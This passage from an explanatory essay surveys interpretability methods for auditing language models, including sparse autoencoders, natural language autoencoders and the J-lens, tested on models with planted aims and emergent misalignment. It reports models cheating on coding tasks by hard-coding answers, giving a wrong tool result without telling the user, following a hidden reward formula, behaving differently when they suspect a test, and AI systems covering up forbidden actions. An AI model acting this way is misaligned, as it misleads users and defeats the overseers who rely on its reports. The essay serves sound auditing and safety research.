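The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that use activations helped on some targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When these models were given the stronger training instead, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target, but on one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without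 them. On the same model, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 by writing the start of the target's replies.

The result for the honesty vector suggests that a vector's label can misdescribe its effect. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the vector by contrasting honest replies with dishonest ones, a standard method. Models steered along it often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to waste time on false leads. The vector seems to have promoted confession whether or not there was anything to confess. In a model without planted aims, a researcher might have taken the same confessions as proof that the vector worked.

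The poor results are partly due to the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder found a latent for the input and output formats of competition problems. The investigator kept asking generic coding questions and never tested for cheating. These success rates therefore measure how well a small model uses each tool, and a better investigator might learn more from the same latents.

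### How planting an aim affects whether anyone can find it

How researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of target and 22.2% for the hardest. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this effect more carefully in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained three quirks into small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

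Even then, the methods produced models that differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average fell to 10.8% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire a preference. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the replies of a model that had it. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one set of models where the researchers tried it, so chance probably doesn't explain the gaps.

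Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the documents usually used to plant a quirk have an unnatural style, which the model picks up in training, and that a tool may be detecting this style rather than the quirk. A student model trained only on another model's ordinary replies wouldn't pick up the style. Diluting the training data with unrelated text should also make a quirk harder to find, but it had no consistent effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

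The main limit on evidence from planted aims is that a model's ordinary values may be less simple and less localised than an aim someone added with a few thousand examples, since the model acquires those values from an enormous range of texts and several stages of training. The best results also came from comparing the altered model's activations with those of the original. That comparison isn't possible for a value like honesty, because there is no version of Gemma that lacks only honesty.

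The size of this problem is uncertain because the models in these experiments had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial. Ordinary values might also be easier to find in one respect, since they affect far more replies than a secret loyalty does. Still, a method that fails on planted aims is unlikely to do better on natural ones, so the failures in these tests are stronger evidence than the successes.

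### Misalignment that nobody planted

Emergent misalignment comes closer to a natural case. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice or asserting that AI was superior to people. The researchers had planted the insecure code but not the broader behaviour, which they had to discover.

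In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned on different data represent emergent misalignment in the same way. They took a misalignment direction from the activations of one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B and removed it from other versions, which had trained on different kinds of bad advice. This largely eliminated the misaligned behaviour in those versions too, so the direction could not have depended only on one dataset.

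However, the models all started from the same Qwen model, which could explain the convergence. For example, pushing the starting model's activations along one axis might make bad medical advice and bad financial advice each more likely by 3 units, while pushing them along a second axis might make bad medical advice more likely by 1 unit and bad financial advice less likely by 1. If training moves the activations in the direction that improves its score fastest, the medical examples will move them along (3, 1) and the financial examples along (3, −1). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even though the two datasets share no examples, because the starting model already had an axis that controls both kinds of bad advice.

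The direction would still be a real feature of the starting model's computation, not an artefact, and would be privileged in the sense that moving along it is an efficient way to change the model's behaviour. But the agreement would be a property of one family of models, so finding the same direction in more fine-tuned versions would add little evidence. A better test would use models that started from different random weights. Researchers could fit a rotation between two such models on neutral text, as McCann did, and check whether it also maps one model's misalignment direction onto the other's.

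*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies a feature that may control whether a model is misaligned. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and looked for latents that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The latent most clearly linked to misalignment was active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, while tests of the model's behaviour still found nothing wrong.

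That early warning is valuable because it doesn't rely on an intervention. But the latent is ambiguous as a description of the model's values. It may show that the model has come to favour harm, or that it has learned to write like a certain kind of character, and the two could be hard to tell apart, as they were for Gemma's evil persona. Training on obviously wrong advice also activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. So the models converged only in part, and how their remaining differences were divided up depended on the autoencoder's dictionary, which would vary with its seed and size.

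Neurons avoid the dictionary problem because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the model it came from. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, models with a hidden trigger, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They report that the comparison helps an auditor find the trained behaviour, and that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This reuse supports the idea that the shared direction comes from the starting model rather than the new data. Like the strongest methods in the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, the comparison requires a copy of the earlier model.

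Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This is a reason not to certify that a model lacks a tendency just because it doesn't show the behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder limits researchers to the dictionary it learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit by describing activations in ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The *reconstructor* predicts the activation from that description alone.

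Both begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. They first practise on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step some runs degenerated into gibberish. The main training then needs no labels. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to get closer to the original activation from the same descriptions. The measure of success is

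fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the squared distance of activations from their mean is typically 1 and the squared error of the reconstructions is 0.3, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model with the planted aim of pleasing reward models. An AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder could discover the aim without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that connected this to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on similar generic text had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't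 reliably improve the success rate. The descriptions helped investigators explain the odd behaviours more than find them, since investigators discovered hardly any more biases with them. When investigators could search the documents used in the first stage of training, a simple search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

The verbaliser behind this result began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already encoded the fake Oxford study, and it might mention the study whatever the activation contains. However, autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the description does depend on the activation. A more direct control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 and count how often it still mentions reward models.

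### Checks on a released model

Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, this time with no planted aim to check the descriptions against. The researchers treated the descriptions as hypotheses and looked for other evidence.

Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is about as strong as confirmation gets for a released model, because the training data is evidence independent of the activations.

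In another case, the model had to use a code-running tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand, and references to deception appeared only at the misreported number. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent of a sparse autoencoder contributes to an output. The model's own earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. The model's behavior looks more like a preference for its own arithmetic than a plan to deceive, although it still didn't tell the user that the tool had returned a different number.

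The descriptions can also be turned into steering vectors. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the service.

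Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens from each reply for descriptions suggesting that the model thought it was being evaluated. They found at least one such description in 4% of ordinary coding conversations, but in more than 5% of the replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers manipulated it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measure, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the measure in the expected direction.

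If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, directions extracted from tests may describe only how it behaves when suspicious. A preference vector trained on thousands of artificial choices between two tasks could easily have this problem. Researchers could check whether the vector's scores still predict the model's choices in conversations where the descriptions show no sign of suspicion.

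### Is a description less arbitrary than a direction?

A natural language autoencoder removes some of the choices researchers make. They don't have to decide how many values there are, collect examples of each or pick a dictionary size. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French only slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy, so two descriptions can differ in every word and still work almost equally well.

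The descriptions also depend on which layer the researcher picks. For the planted aim, that choice decided whether reward models appeared at all. The format of the Claude-written summaries persisted through training, and so may some of the assumptions in those summaries about what is worth mentioning. The training objective also favours whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations. If a model's inclination to be candid accounted for 1% of that variation, leaving it out of every description would lower the fraction explained by only about 0.01, and the descriptions already miss 0.2 to 0.4. Sparse autoencoders miss rare or faint features for much the same reason.

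Unlike directions, descriptions can also be false, and a fluent sentence is easier to believe than a list of numbers. The verbalisers often invented details, such as a historical source that didn't appear in the text, and the rate of false claims didn't fall with training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable, as were those that recurred over several tokens. Researchers can catch an invented source by reading the text, but they can't check a statement like "the model wants the user's approval" that way.

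Text descriptions also leave the question of directions open. The reconstructor turns any two descriptions into a difference vector, so a researcher could change "wants to be honest" to "wants to seem honest" and get a direction for the contrast. If several wordings of that contrast gave nearly parallel directions, most of the structure would come from the model. If the directions were far apart, they would depend on the choice of words, much as a difference in means depends on the choice of examples.

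### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Another approach relies on the model's own vocabulary. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap use to read neurons. According to the summary in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the paper argues that a model can report, reason with and flexibly use a small part of what it represents, while the rest of its processing runs automatically. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that makes a similar division in the brain. Anthropic published outside commentaries on the work, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache, and one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who replicated some of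 the findings on an open model.

The J-lens identifies these concepts by their effect on later output. For each word, it takes the gradient g, which gives the change in the word's score for a small change in each entry of the activation, and averages it over many contexts. Roughly, the lens then scores the word as

ḡ·h

where ḡ is the average gradient and h is the activation. If the gradient for "honest" is (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in another, the average is (1, 1), and an activation of (3, 1) gets a score of 4. Every word therefore has its own direction at every layer, and nobody has to label any examples.

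These directions depend on the model's computation much more than a difference in means does, but they still depend on the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version of the lens sorts activations into clusters, computes an average for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. If it discarded the second context in the example, the direction for "honest" would become (2, 0), 45 degrees from the original. The new version is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, which is a good reason for the change, but someone had to choose that goal.

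The lens also measures something closer to a topic than to a value. A model playing a con artist may be about to call itself honest, and its activation would then score highly for "honest". The lens is better suited to revealing a model's unspoken thought, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, than a steady inclination that slightly affects many word choices.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

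Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed several of these tools, now focuses mainly on models' unspoken thoughts. It gives full decomposition a lower priority than work that could help with safety soon. Lindsey expects that work to be useful either immediately or within about 18 months. The team also does more general research on how models think.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so developers who only read what a model writes will miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability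 team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These reasons concern urgency and leave open whether a privileged decomposition exists, but they change which claims matter most in practice. An investigator who wants to know why a model covered up a forbidden action needs a cause that other evidence can confirm, as the faulty training examples confirmed the explanation of the Russian replies. It doesn't matter for that purpose whether another method would have divided the same activations differently, though it would matter to someone who wanted to list everything the model values. Neither team now treats a complete list of a model's parts as its main goal.
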